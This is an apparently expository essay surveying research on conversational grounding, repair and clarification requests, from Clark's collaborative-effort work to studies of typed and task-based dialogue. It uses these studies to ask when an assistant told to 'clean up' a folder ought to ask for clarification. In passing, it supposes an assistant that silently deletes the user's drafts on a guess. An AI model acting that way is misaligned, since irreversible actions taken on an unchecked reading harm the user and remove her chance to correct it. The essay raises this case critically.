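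| Asynchrony | Losing precise timing | A spoken "yes" lands on the word it answers, but a typed one may arrive two sentences later |
| Speaker change | Handing over the turn | In a room this takes an instant, but by post it takes another letter |
| Display | Showing something | A finger can pick out one flower, but an email needs a photograph or a description |
| Fault | Making a mistake | A blunder in an email looks worse than a slip of the tongue, because the writer had time to fix it |
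| Repair | Putting a mistake right | "To the left, I mean, to the right" takes a second, but a wrong date in a letter needs another letter |

People can often reduce one kind of effort by putting in more of another. Someone writing a letter can spend an hour on its wording because the reader isn't waiting. On the telephone the same care would produce awkward silences, so the speaker settles for a rougher sentence and lets the listener help. Similarly, a speaker who corrects herself spares both of them extra turns.

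### Why people write in larger pieces

Philip Cohen recorded tutors explaining, by telephone or keyboard, how to assemble a water pump to students. On the telephone, a tutor would mention "a little plastic blue cap", wait for the student's "Yep", and then say where to put it. A tutor at a keyboard would use a single message to identify the cap and say what to screw it onto.

Clark and Brennan explain this by the demands of each medium. On the telephone, adding an utterance and changing speakers both take little effort, so tutors can check each object. At a keyboard, both take more effort, so tutors check after larger pieces. They may also word each piece more carefully, because repairs take more effort too. But delays are still about as much of a problem as they are on the telephone, so tutors can't take as long over the wording as a letter writer could. Clark and Brennan therefore expect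 more misunderstandings at the keyboard, each of which takes the pair more work to clear up.

The explanation is plausible, but Clark and Brennan applied it to Cohen's results afterwards and didn't measure any of the costs. Without measurements, it is easy to find a cost that explains whatever people did. Even if the explanation is wrong, the difference in the size of the pieces remains, and it matters for typed requests. A user who puts three instructions in one message gives her reader no chance to ask about the first before she writes the second. The costs are also relevant to whether an assistant should stop and ask, because each question adds another change of turn.

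### Whose effort do people save?

Under the principle of least collaborative effort, people minimise the pair's total work, but Davies thinks each person minimises their own. In *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, she objects that researchers often treat shorter utterances as easier, which they are not necessarily. She adds that changes in how people talk often make more work for one partner than for the other.

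Davies rereads the tangram results this way. On the first trial, the director avoids the work of giving a perfect description and leaves the matcher to ask questions. This may take the least effort for the pair, but it certainly takes less for the director. Michael Schober ran a similar game in which the two partners saw the display from different angles. His directors began by describing things from the matcher's viewpoint, and over time they moved to descriptions that favoured neither partner. This change can be read as reducing the effort for both, but Davies points out that the director had been doing the hard part and had now passed some of it on to the matcher.

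Her best example comes from an experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs. Pairs had to work out a route through a city from two maps, each with half of its squares blocked out. Some people were told to learn the route well enough to direct a driver, and others only to estimate how long the drive would take. Everyone then redrew the route on a full map. When both partners had the stricter goal, they talked longer than other pairs, but their maps were no more accurate than those of pairs with the looser goal. Mixed pairs did worse than either, especially the partners with the stricter goal.

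Wilkes-Gibbs took this to mean that the stricter partners were adapting to the other person's needs. Davies replies that this doesn't explain why the stricter partners did so badly themselves. In her view, they readily gave up their careful approach, while the casual partners kept to their easy one. If so, the pair settled on the lower level of effort even though one of them needed more.

Davies also tested the two principles on 32 of the Map Task dialogues, in which the giver's map and the follower's differ slightly. Her alternative, which comes from Nigel Shadbolt's work on computer agents, is that speakers do no more processing than they need to reach a goal. A careful giver asks "Do you have a burnt cottage?" before sending the follower past it. A giver who takes a risk says to go past the burnt cottage without asking, which avoids a question if the cottage is on the follower's map.

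In one dialogue, the giver sends the follower up to "the youth hostel" without asking whether it is on the other map. The follower says "There is no youth hostel." The giver carries on with "Then about three inches" and explains only after the follower asks where the youth hostel was. The follower eventually draws that part of the route correctly, but has to work to get the answer because the giver skipped one short question.

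Davies scored each dialogue for the effort speakers put in and for the places where, in her judgement, they should have done something and didn't. Her results are mixed:

- The dialogues didn't become significantly shorter with practice, and overall effort didn't fall. Davies allows that this may be because the Map Task repeats the kind of task without repeating its content, as the tangram game does.
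- Speakers did get better at choosing where to spend effort. They less often failed to check understanding or to introduce a landmark that only one map had, and the followers' routes improved.
- Dialogues with more omissions tended to produce worse routes.
- Partners who contributed similar amounts of the most effortful talk did much better. The correlation between equal effort and success was 0.82.

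She concludes that people each save their own effort. *Principles we talk by* (2007), a journal article on the same tests, adds that this can harm the dialogue and the task.

The evidence for that conclusion is not decisive. Davies derives the same prediction from both principles, so the correlation of 0.82 can't distinguish between them. Skipped questions can't always distinguish between them either. About eight in eleven landmarks were on both maps, so a giver who asked about every one would usually have wasted a question and an answer, and taking the risk could require the least effort from the pair. The principles make different predictions when one person saves effort by creating a larger amount of work for the other. The giver who ignored "There is no youth hostel" seems to have done that, but one such exchange doesn't show that people usually talk this way.

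### Speakers and listeners who start from their own view

Another objection is that people often can't share the work well because they don't keep track of what their partner knows. Boaz Keysar and William Horton have argued that common ground is too elaborate to guide people moment by moment, and that people use it only as a last resort.

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked listeners' eye movements as they followed a speaker's instructions to move objects, some of which only the listeners could see. Suppose the speaker can see two candles and asks for "the small candle", while the listener can also see a third, smaller one. A listener who relied on common ground from the start would ignore the third candle. But in two experiments, listeners did consider objects hidden from the speaker, then had to correct themselves using what they knew about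 the speaker's view.

Speakers seem to have a related problem. A grant summary on Grantome describes Keysar's research as dealing with people who think their intentions are more transparent than they are, and it lists a paper with Anne Henly on speakers who overestimate how effective they have been. The summary is weak evidence, but the idea would explain why a giver mentions a youth hostel without checking. The giver can see it, and it may not occur to him that the follower can't.

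*Let's you do that* (2007) tested how far speakers look for evidence of what a listener knows. Instructors guided a follower along a map route while a marker showed where the follower appeared to be looking. The follower was working with the experimenters, and the gaze was simulated. The study describes three accounts of who is responsible for tracking what each person knows. In the first, each person has to take in what the other knows before speaking. In the second, which draws on least collaborative effort, each person only has to report what they alone know. In the third, from Horton and Richard Gerrig, speakers try to track what the listener knows within the limits of their own memory and attention.

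An instructor who ignored the marker would be failing under the first account, but under the second he could be dividing the work sensibly, because the follower knows what is on her own map and can say when something is missing. This only works if she speaks up and he listens.

Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, also asks researchers for stricter evidence before they credit people with using common ground. In the tangram game, the director himself knew everything he shared with the matcher. If he said "the ice skater" on trial 6, researchers couldn't tell from his words whether he chose the phrase because the two had agreed on it or just because he remembered using it.

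### What live partners add

The tape recorder results help answer Keysar's challenge. People talking to a machine remember their own phrases as well as people talking to a partner do, but they shorten them less, so the partner makes a difference. They still shorten them somewhat, which suggests that part of the fall from 41 words to 8 came from the director's own memory.

In experiments reported in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004), pairs of people working together also changed how they talked according to how much they could both see. A shared view helped them ground what they said efficiently and work faster and better. It helped most when the task was visually complex or the pair had no simple words for what they saw, and it helped less when the picture was delayed.

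These results are compatible with the eye-tracking ones. Keysar and colleagues measured the first moments of understanding, when a listener may start from her own view. Over a whole exchange, her partner can see or hear that she has the wrong object and say so. People can be poor at imagining each other's view and still do well together, as long as they quickly get evidence of a misunderstanding and someone acts on it. For example, an instructor who sees his partner move the wrong piece can correct her without working out what she believes about it.

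The strong form of the principle, that people minimise the sum of their efforts, therefore remains unproven. Nobody in this debate has a direct measure of that sum, and word counts are not one. There is good support for the more modest claim that speakers often begin with something imperfect, listeners help to complete it, and the phrases they agree on save both of them work later. By the last tangram trials, directors were saying less and matchers were asking less, so neither seems to have saved effort by shifting it to the other.

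The user's request may be an ordinary first attempt of this kind, or she may not have noticed that "clean up" could mean two things. A colleague can handle either case by asking "Archive the drafts?" and waiting for a yes. An assistant that deletes them without asking skips the listener's share of the work, and the user has far more work to do on Friday morning.

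## Repair: how people signal and fix misunderstanding

A colleague who asks "Archive the drafts?" is starting an other-initiated repair, in which a listener signals trouble with what someone said and the speaker usually fixes it. People also repair their own talk, often before anyone else notices a problem. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied both practices in tapes of everyday talk and concluded that they belong to one system.

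Conversation analysts chose the word "repair" because people often rework talk that contains no mistake. One man says "the bell r-", stops, and continues with "the doorbell rang", although "bell" would have done. People also leave mistakes alone. An Avon saleswoman tells a customer that one perfume "is the newest fragrances", and the customer just says "Uh huh". Any stretch of talk can therefore become a trouble source, the part that a repair deals with, and looking for errors won't show where the trouble will be. The user's request to "clean up", for example, may need repair even though her English is correct.

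### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Starting a repair and completing it are separate steps, and either person can do either one. Schegloff and colleagues give examples of all four combinations:

- The speaker does both. Someone says "this year" and then "I mean this quarter".
- The listener starts and the speaker finishes. Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan says "Well he was."
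- The speaker starts and the listener finishes. Someone can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- The listener does both. Someone says that a group was just playing around, and the listener says "fooling around".

Nearly all repairs start at one of a few points close to the trouble source. The constructed examples below show these points in a conversation where the user gives the folder job to a colleague called Sam. The first four rows follow the 1977 paper, and the last two follow Schegloff's *Repair after Next Turn* (1992).

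| Where the repair starts | Who starts it | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | Speaker | The user says "Could you clean up the client, no, the shared folder?" |
| Just after the turn | Speaker | She says "Could you clean up the shared folder?" and adds "The one with the drafts" before Sam answers |
| Next turn | Listener | She makes the request, he asks "Which folder?", and she says "The one with the drafts" |
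| Third turn | Speaker | She asks him to clean up the client folder, he says "Mm hm", and she says "I mean the shared folder" |
| Third position | Speaker | She makes the request, he says "Sure, I'll delete the old drafts", and she says "No, I don't mean delete them, I mean archive them" |
| Fourth position | Listener | She makes the request, he says "Sure", she says "Tell me when they're in the archive", and he says "Oh, you want them archived" |

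In both the third-turn and third-position examples, the user repairs her request after Sam responds. She catches her own slip in the third-turn example, where his "Mm hm" gave no sign of how he had understood her. In the third-position example, she realizes from his reply that he misunderstood her.

### Why speakers mostly repair their own talk

Speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, using "preference" to describe how conversation is organised rather than what people want. Speakers get the earliest chances to start a repair, and they usually complete it immediately.

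Listeners hold back from correcting a speaker. In one recording of three children playing tag in the water, Steven counts up to six and continues "eleven eight nine ten". Susan could have objected at "eleven", but waits until he has finished. Listeners often leave a short silence as well, which gives the speaker another chance to notice the problem.

Even when listeners speak up, they usually point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it. For example, Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there", Al asks "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry." Al seems to have known the right word already. When listeners do correct a speaker, they often phrase the correction as a guess, such as "You mean narrow?", or as a joke.

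Schegloff and colleagues explain that listeners rarely correct speakers because a listener who understands well enough to correct the speaker also understands well enough to reply, and so should reply. They mention one apparent exception, parents correcting young children, but had only limited recordings of it.

By the same reasoning, an assistant with good grounds for thinking that "clean up" means archiving should start archiving instead of delaying the user with a question. If it has no good grounds for choosing archiving over deleting, it should ask her, because she knows what she meant. A silent guess gives her no chance to fix her own request. People probably make plenty of silent guesses too, but correct ones leave nothing in a transcript for researchers to count.

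### When the reply shows the misunderstanding

In third-position repair, a speaker corrects a misunderstanding after the listener's reply has revealed it. In one of Schegloff's examples, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He takes her to mean the shelters, says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing them out. She says "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads", he says "Oh!", and he soon starts again with a road, Broadway. As with the question about who evaluates the property, only the answer revealed the misunderstanding.

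These repairs have up to four parts, which nearly always come in the same order:

1. An opening word, usually "no".
2. An acceptance of the reply, such as "that's okay", mostly when the listener has heard a complaint and apologised or made an excuse.
3. A rejection of the misunderstanding, such as "I don't mean on the shelters".
4. The repair itself, which usually begins with "I mean".

Speakers can leave out any of the four. In the repair itself, they tend to contrast what they said with the misunderstanding, reword it, give specific examples or explain it, and they rarely just repeat it. For example, a radio host asks a caller who fears driving over bridges what the caller is afraid of, and the caller doesn't know. The host asks instead what kind of fear it is, then offers driving off the edge or getting hit as possible answers.

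The repair lets the listener respond again, this time to what the speaker meant. This was easy for the engineer, who had only pointed at some shelters, but an agent that has already deleted the drafts has more to undo.

A third-position repair can come later than the third turn. In another radio call, a teenager says that suburban kids don't usually rob for the sake of the object. About a page and a half of transcript later, the host mentions a "kid who robs a store", and the teenager explains that he meant things like broken school windows. The teenager could still make the repair because the remark showed how the host had understood "rob". A message such as "I've cleaned up the shared folder" doesn't show how the assistant understood the request, so it doesn't give the user the same chance to correct a misunderstanding.

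In fourth position, the listener realises the mistake. In one case, a civil defence director telephones the manager of a truck yard at home and says "Phil!" The manager's son, who is also called Phil, says yes. When the director asks about requests for trucks, the son says "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff had only a handful of such cases, and he attributes this to how few misunderstandings last this long.

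### The last defence of shared understanding

Schegloff calls repair in third and fourth position the last defence that conversation regularly provides for intersubjectivity, people's shared grasp of what they are saying and doing. He thinks people maintain this grasp by relying on each reply for evidence of how the previous remark was understood, which the first speaker can then accept or correct. Sociologists had often assumed that people share this grasp because they grew up in the same culture and so have much the same knowledge, but Schegloff thinks upbringing can't prepare people for every remark they will hear.

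This check happens without anyone planning it, as long as people keep building on what was said before. Once they have moved on, nothing regularly prompts them to look back, and the misunderstanding will come to light only if the subject matters again, which may never happen. *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* (Ekberg, 2012) examines a rare case in which people dealt with trouble after these opportunities had passed.

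People also don't always correct a misunderstanding when they have the chance. In one phone call, Betty remarks to her sister Ann that Ann's husband, Bud, can't have gone golfing then. Ann thinks Betty means her, and complains that she has been told not to go boating or play golf. Betty could have said "No, I mean Bud". Instead she says "Awww" and asks "Bud wasn't playing golf?" as if for the first time.

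Betty got her answer anyway, but Schegloff notes that a speaker who lets a misunderstanding pass may seem to have endorsed it, and that people sometimes prefer this to starting a repair. A user might also let it pass when an assistant gets a minor point wrong, and the assistant would then have no sign that she disagreed.

### Three kinds of question, in twelve languages

Listeners' questions differ in how precisely they locate the trouble. Schegloff and colleagues rank "Huh?" as the weakest question. Stronger ones use a word like "Who?" or repeat part of what the speaker said, and the strongest offer a possible meaning after "You mean". People tend to ask a stronger question when a weaker one doesn't work. For example, one listener hears that a cousin "teaches there" and asks "Where", then "Columbia?", and then "You mean Manhattan?"

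*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this pattern holds beyond English. The researchers filmed families and friends talking informally, often while eating, cooking or playing games. The conversations were in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (from Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, the researchers found 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. On average, 92% of the cases in a language belonged to one of three types.

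| Type | What the listener does | Example | Average length | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | Signals trouble without locating it | "Huh?" | 3.7 characters | The speaker repeats the whole turn |
| Restricted request | Asks about one part | "Who?" | 10.4 characters | The speaker repeats or clarifies that part |
| Restricted offer | Suggests a reading to confirm | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 characters | "Yeah" |

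The choice of "Huh?" and similar open requests depended heavily on the circumstances. The estimated probability that a listener would choose one was 39% without any interference. It rose to 78% if there was noise during the speaker's turn, and to 76% if someone else was talking or the listener was busy with something else. It fell to 9% if the turn that caused the trouble was an answer to a question, probably because answers are easier to anticipate. These effects were the same in every language, although open requests were more common in some languages than in others.

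Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people follow a principle of specificity by asking the most specific question they can. They see some altruism in this, since it would be less work for a listener to say "Huh?" every time and leave the rest to the speaker. The pattern is well supported, but the motive is less certain, because a listener who asks "Who?" also gets the name she needs sooner and might be asking purely for her own benefit. Davies makes a similar objection to least collaborative effort.

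The researchers also measured how much talk a repair takes. Their principle of conservation is that a repair takes no more talk than the turn it fixes. The original turn was about 1.2 times as long as the question and its answer combined. When the researchers matched repairs with randomly chosen turns instead, the repairs were about 1.7 times as long as those turns.

Their third principle, division of labour, is about how the two people split that talk. The speaker does nearly all of it when the listener says "Huh?". The listener's share is larger with a restricted request and largest with a restricted offer. The researchers measured talk by counting characters, which correlate closely with how long a turn takes to say. But character counts don't measure the thought a listener puts into a good guess.

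The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes is also a poor measure of how often people ask when something is unclear. The researchers counted only trouble that a listener raised, and couldn't count misunderstandings that nobody mentioned. Some of the trouble came from noise and interruptions, which typed requests avoid. The conversations were relaxed and between people who knew one another well, so the rate may differ when people work on a task together or talk to a stranger. Dingemanse and colleagues offer their findings as a baseline for studying other settings.

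### What a clarification request is about

Whether a question is open or restricted doesn't settle what kind of trouble the listener is having. In *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages*, Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer (2014) use a ladder of four levels that Clark developed from the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin. At the first three, the listener attends to the speaker, identifies the words and recognises what they mean, much as in Clark and Schaefer's four states. At the fourth, the listener considers what the speaker is proposing they do together.

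Success at one level is evidence of success at all the levels below it. A listener who asks "Who?" has heard some words and recognised that they refer to a person, while one who says "Huh?" may have noticed only that someone spoke.

Typed requests can involve trouble at most of these levels. If the user asks an agent to clean up the folder, it could ask about any of the following:

- **Her words.** If she has typed "shred folder", it can ask whether she meant "shared folder".
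- **What she is referring to.** It can ask which shared folder she has in mind.
- **What she means.** It can ask whether cleaning up includes deleting anything.
- **What she wants to achieve.** It can ask whether the auditors need to find files by date or by client.

Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001) wanted to build a dialogue system that could handle clarification requests. For *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, they searched about 150,000 words of dialogue from the British National Corpus and sorted the requests they found by form.

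| Form | Example | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | "Pardon?" | Over 25% |
| Repeated fragment | "Two people?", after someone says there are only two people in the class | Over 25% |
| Spelt-out question | "What do you mean?" | Over 10% |
| Question word | "Who?", after someone says "she's taken" | Over 10% |
| Repeated sentence | "You phoned him?" | About 5% or less |
| Gap | "Some?", to get the missing word in "Can I have some toast please?" | About 5% or less |
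| Gap filler | "Tacos?", when someone trails off after "enchiladas or" | About 5% or less |

Purver and colleagues also sorted the clarification requests by what the listener wanted to know. In nearly half, the listener was checking the point of the previous remark, as in "Are you saying that there are two people?", which they call a clausal reading. About 35% had a lexical reading, in which the listener wanted to know which words the speaker had used. About 15% had a constituent reading, in which the listener wanted to know who or what an expression referred to, or what it meant. They also describe a correction reading ("Did you intend to say X instead of Y?"), but suspect it is only a special use of the others. None of these readings is specifically about the purpose behind a request.

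### One short question, several readings

People can use the same words to ask for different things. In one of the British recordings, George mentions a piece of "spunyarn", and his listener says "Spunyarn?" George confirms the word by replying "Spunyarn, yes", but the listener wants to know what it means and asks "What's spunyarn?" George then explains that it is like tarred rope.

Purver and colleagues imagine a similar problem for a travel system that asks a caller whether to go via Paris or Amsterdam. If the caller says "Paris?", she might want the system to confirm the word, say which Paris it means, or tell her more about that route. In their worst case, the system treats "Paris?" as her answer, books the ticket and says goodbye.

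Speakers can sometimes tell what a listener wants from their tone of voice, a cue that is missing in writing. Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer cite Schegloff's finding that English listeners use "What?" with a fully rising tone to ask the speaker to repeat the whole turn, and "What" with a falling tone to ask about one item in it. For example, when Shane says "Lemme have some", Michael says "What" with a falling tone, and Shane answers "Saline solution".

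If an assistant replied "Clean up?" to the request about the folder, the user might answer "Yes, please." She would have confirmed her request, as George did, but the assistant would still not know whether to delete the drafts.

The proportions that Purver and colleagues report depend on how well the speakers themselves resolved these ambiguities. Only one expert labelled the requests. When a request was ambiguous, the expert chose the reading that the other person had responded to, unless the asker then objected. An asker who got the wrong kind of answer and didn't object would therefore count as having wanted that answer.

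### Three questions about the folder

If the assistant can't tell what the user wants done with the folder, it could ask "What do you mean?", "Which files?" or "You want the old drafts deleted?" These questions roughly match the three types in the twelve-language study, and each requires a different kind of answer from the user.

"What do you mean?" leaves the user with the most work. In speech, people can often answer "Huh?" by repeating themselves, but the assistant already has the user's exact words, so repeating them won't help. The user has to work out which part of the request was unclear and rephrase it. They may have no idea which part it was, because a phrase like "clean up" has only one meaning to them. They may also give up. In one recording that Schegloff and colleagues studied, Roger asks his friends what they think, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger tells him to forget it.

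"Which files?" is easier for the user to answer, because she can just say "The old drafts." But Dingemanse and colleagues point out that someone who asks about one part of a remark also signals that they have understood the rest. The user could fairly conclude that the assistant already knows what to do with the files. If it has silently taken "clean up" to mean "delete", it will use her answer to choose which files to delete.

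To ask "You want the old drafts deleted?", the assistant has to do most of the interpreting itself. The user can then answer in one word, and here a "no" saves the drafts. She will probably also say what she wants instead. When one listener in the recordings asks whether a speaker means taking a laxative at night, the speaker says "No, suppositories." Schegloff and colleagues found that people commonly correct wrong guesses this directly, because the listener has invited the correction.

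A suggested interpretation can also steer the user's answer, especially if it is nearly right. Suppose the assistant asks "You want all drafts from before January archived?" and the user had been thinking of last April. She may say yes because January seems close enough, because she assumes the assistant has a reason for choosing it, or because saying no would mean explaining herself. She may also forget to mention that she wanted the remaining files sorted, since the question is only about drafts.

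These studies don't show how often people accept a wrong reading. Dingemanse and colleagues found that speakers gave the shortest answers to restricted offers, relative to the length of the original turn. A quick "yeah" could mean that the listener guessed correctly or that the speaker didn't bother to object, as Betty didn't with Ann. The assistant can make its question less leading by naming the alternatives: "Should I archive the old drafts, delete them, or leave them and sort the folder?" The user has more to read but can still answer in a word or two, although the option she wants may not be on the list.

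## How often people ask and how often they guess

The idea that an assistant should check before cleaning up the folder depends partly on the belief that a sensible colleague would check. Researchers have found that clarification requests make up roughly one turn in twenty in several collections of recorded talk. People may ask so rarely because they usually understand each other, or because they often guess.

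### What the counts include

Purver and colleagues found that clarification requests made up just under 4% of sentences in British recordings of everyday talk, and just under 3% when they included settings such as school lessons and business meetings. Rieser and Moore (2005), in *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues*, counted turns instead of sentences. They found 98 requests in 2,098 turns, or 4.6%, in 31 telephone calls in which an experienced travel agent booked trips for members of a university research group. In German conversations where people worked on a problem together, the figure was 5.8% of turns.

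Many of these questions differ from a question about the folder. In the travel calls, 31% of the requests came from trouble hearing, and another 4% from doubt about whether the other person was still on the line. Excluding these leaves 64 requests, about one for every 33 turns. The largest group, 40%, asked who or what a phrase referred to. Only 8% asked what the other person intended.

In 73% of the requests, the person asking already had a guess and wanted to confirm it. When one customer says he will be returning "on Thursday the fifth", the agent asks "The fifth of February?" The agent could have asked which month he meant, but Rieser and Moore noticed that agents tended to propose the most reasonable month. A yes or no was enough to answer 64% of the requests.

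Rieser and Moore conclude that people are more cautious about understanding when they have a task to do. They found that in the travel calls, 6% of clarification requests got no response, compared with 17% in the British recordings, and people more often asked straight after the unclear remark. The evidence that people ask more often during tasks is weaker, because the difference from the British rate was statistically significant for the German conversations but not for the travel calls.

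Like the twelve-language repair rate, these rates leave out the unclear remarks that listeners let pass, so they don't show how often people ask when something is unclear. A rate of 4.6% could mean that the agent and her customers asked about nearly every unclear remark or only one in ten.

### Builders who act first

A better test needs a separate record of what was ambiguous. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, made one from 100 typed conversations in a version of the video game Minecraft. In each, an "architect" can see a target structure made of coloured blocks but can't place any, and a "builder" places the blocks by following the architect's instructions. Other researchers had already labelled the builders' and architects' questions, and a different group had labelled the ambiguous references. Madge and colleagues combined the two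 sets of labels.

Madge and colleagues found 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. At least one clarification question appeared in 77% of the conversations, and at least one confirmation question in 75%. They report that the two kinds made up 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but dividing by their own total of 3,343 utterances gives 5.4% and 6.5%, so they may have divided by a count of smaller units. Together, the two kinds come to about 7% using the reported percentages and 12% using the recalculated ones, so questions seem to have been more common than in the other collections.

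Hardly any of the questions were about ambiguous references. The conversations contained 40 phrases with two or more possible referents, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks has two ends. Of these, 16 referred to things in the game world, and no builder asked about any of them at the time. The other 24 referred to something in the conversation, and only one was close to something a participant later asked about.

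Some of this ambiguity was harmless. If an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. The finding is weaker than it first appears because there were only 40 phrases, and a sensible person would have accepted many of them without asking for clarification.

Builders were more willing to ask about missing details. They asked "what color blocks?", "how should they be oriented" and "diagonally or nah?" These builders seem to have found missing details easier to notice than ambiguity, the opposite of what *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues. One likely reason is that a builder can't place a block without choosing a colour, but can settle on one end of the row without realising that there was a choice. Similarly, an agent asked to "clean up" old drafts has to choose a date to decide which ones count as "old",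 but it can act on one meaning of "clean up" without noticing the other.

Builders also often acted first and then asked "like that?" or "is this right?" Madge and colleagues interpret these questions as a signal that the builder has finished and is ready for a correction or the next instruction. This works because the architect can compare the blocks with the target and spot a wrong guess within seconds.

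In other settings, too, people can sometimes use actions instead of questions. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes recordings of people playing a cooperative game, in which players settled ambiguities through gaze and actions as well as clarification requests. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, filmed pairs in which one person told the other how to build Lego models. They argue that speakers watch for signs of understanding and change what they are saying partway through if necessary. A builder who hovers over the wrong spot may therefore get a correction without asking. Transcripts that record only words leave out these signals, so they will make people look less careful than they are.

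### A guess that led to rework

Acting first can still waste effort. In one of the Minecraft conversations, the builder has finished part of a structure when the architect writes "now the same thing on the other side". The instruction could mean an exact copy or a mirror image, and "the other side" depends on where the middle is. The builder adds blocks without asking. The architect replies "that but on the other side", and the builder has to make extensive changes before the architect writes "there".

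A short question could have prevented this, and a language model given the same instruction did ask about mirroring. But the builder lost only some time, because blocks are easy to remove in the game. Madge and colleagues give just one other example of this kind, and they didn't measure whether asking more would have helped builders finish sooner. A builder who asked about all 40 ambiguous phrases might well have spent more time on questions than on rework.

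### When people know they haven't understood

The Minecraft builders may not have noticed the ambiguity. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze studied people who could hardly miss that something had gone wrong. He placed a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, between two people. The user had to find a department on a simulated campus, and the operator had a map and gave directions by voice. The operator couldn't hear the user or see where she was, and could only read the recogniser's text, which had a word error rate of about 42%.

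One operator asks "Do you see a wooden house in front of you?" The user says she is passing the wooden house now, but the operator's screen shows "yes crossing address now". He then asks "Can you see a restaurant sign?" rather than asking her to repeat what she said. Her answer would let him check whether she is where he thinks she is.

*Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a longer account of the experiment, covers 40 conversations between eight pairs. When operators had understood nothing of what the user said, they signalled this only about a third of the time. In another third of cases they gave the next direction anyway, and in the rest they asked about the user's position. In interviews afterwards, users said that the operators had almost always understood them.

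The questions about position worked better than admitting to not understanding. After one of them, operators understood more of the user's next remark than usual, whereas requests to repeat brought no improvement. Users also felt less successful when operators had signalled more often that they didn't understand, but how often operators had actually failed to understand made no measurable difference. These are correlations from a small number of pairs, but they help explain why people avoid saying "I don't understand".

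Most of the operators' guesses were safe. They were good at telling which words on the screen were wrong, so they seldom acted on a false interpretation. The map also let them test a guess, because a user who couldn't see the restaurant sign would say so. An agent cleaning up the folder can look for similar evidence, such as an existing archive, but there may be no file that would show a decision to delete was wrong.

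People also ask more when they need the exact words. David Schlangen and Raquel Fernández added the same amount of noise to conversations in which people dictated to each other and conversations in which they solved a problem. Clarification requests were much more common during dictation, since people solving a problem can often do without a missing word.

### Do questions cause success or follow trouble?

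In *Predictions of Miscommunication In Verbal Communication During Collaborative Joint Action*, Paxton, Roche and colleagues report that more successful communication involved fewer questions, less ambiguous language and a higher proportion of words that carried content. They had 20 pairs of students assemble animal puzzles of about 27 pieces. The partners couldn't see each other or each other's pieces or instruction cards, so they had to do everything by talking.

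Every pair finished its puzzle, so "successful" describes individual turns, not the final result. The researchers measured whether a turn was a reply to a question but didn't directly count the questions each person asked. They had expected replies to questions to be associated with success.

The questions probably didn't cause the failures. People ask when they are already confused, so a turn that follows a question will often come from a difficult part of the task. Clear instructions could also explain the pattern, by making success more likely and questions unnecessary.

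The pattern also appears in *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?*, in which pairs took turns describing shapes over 72 trials. They succeeded less often on trials where the listener started a repair. The describer was also less confident on those trials, which suggests that both partners could tell they were having trouble with the shape.

*Semantic Adaptation to the Interpretation of Gradable Adjectives via Active Linguistic Interaction* deals with gradable adjectives, words like "big" that have no fixed cut-off. Participants who could ask questions did so in 213 of 640 cases (33%). They then judged correctly in 187 of those 213, and the researchers conclude that asking improved communication. In the other two-thirds of cases, participants went ahead without asking, even though the task was built around an uncertain meaning. The researchers attribute this to the effort that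 asking takes.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

People can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed, and they can miss very large ones. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), pairs of students chatted by text message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to students discussing a cartoon of different people. When the researchers described a mix-up like this to 20 other students and professors, all of them said it would be noticeable.

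At the end, the researchers told participants that half of them had received messages meant for someone else, and offered $3 for correctly saying whether they had. Of the 34 people whose answers were consistent enough to use, 13 said that all the messages had come from their partner. Depending on the task and which conversations the researchers included, between 27% and 42% of participants missed the mix-up.

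The true figure may be higher. In a control group of 20 people whose chats had not been altered, six wrongly thought they had received someone else's messages, so some people who answered correctly in the main experiment may have been guessing. But the samples were small, and nobody had much reason to care about the cartoons.

Galantucci and Roberts suggest that people expect what they read to be relevant, so they explain away remarks that don't fit. People may also avoid raising a problem to keep the conversation friendly. This second explanation accounts for their silence during the chat better than for their wrong answers afterwards, when correct answers earned money.

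Yeshiva University describes a later experiment by Galantucci, Roberts and Benjamin Langstein on face-to-face conversation. Eight minutes into each of 30 conversations, a person working with the researchers said "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which linguists use as an example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. The researchers again found that people often fail to notice such nonsense. A misreading of "clean up" should be even harder to notice, because every message about it would make sense.

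Speakers have a similar weakness. In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. The speakers thought their listeners had understood them more often than the listeners actually had. A user who means "archive" may likewise think her request makes this clear, and give no more detail.

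People have some sense of when communication has failed. In the shape-describing experiment, listeners were less confident on average in the trials where it had. But a listener may still not recognise a particular mistake, or may recognise it and say nothing.

### Where people have to check

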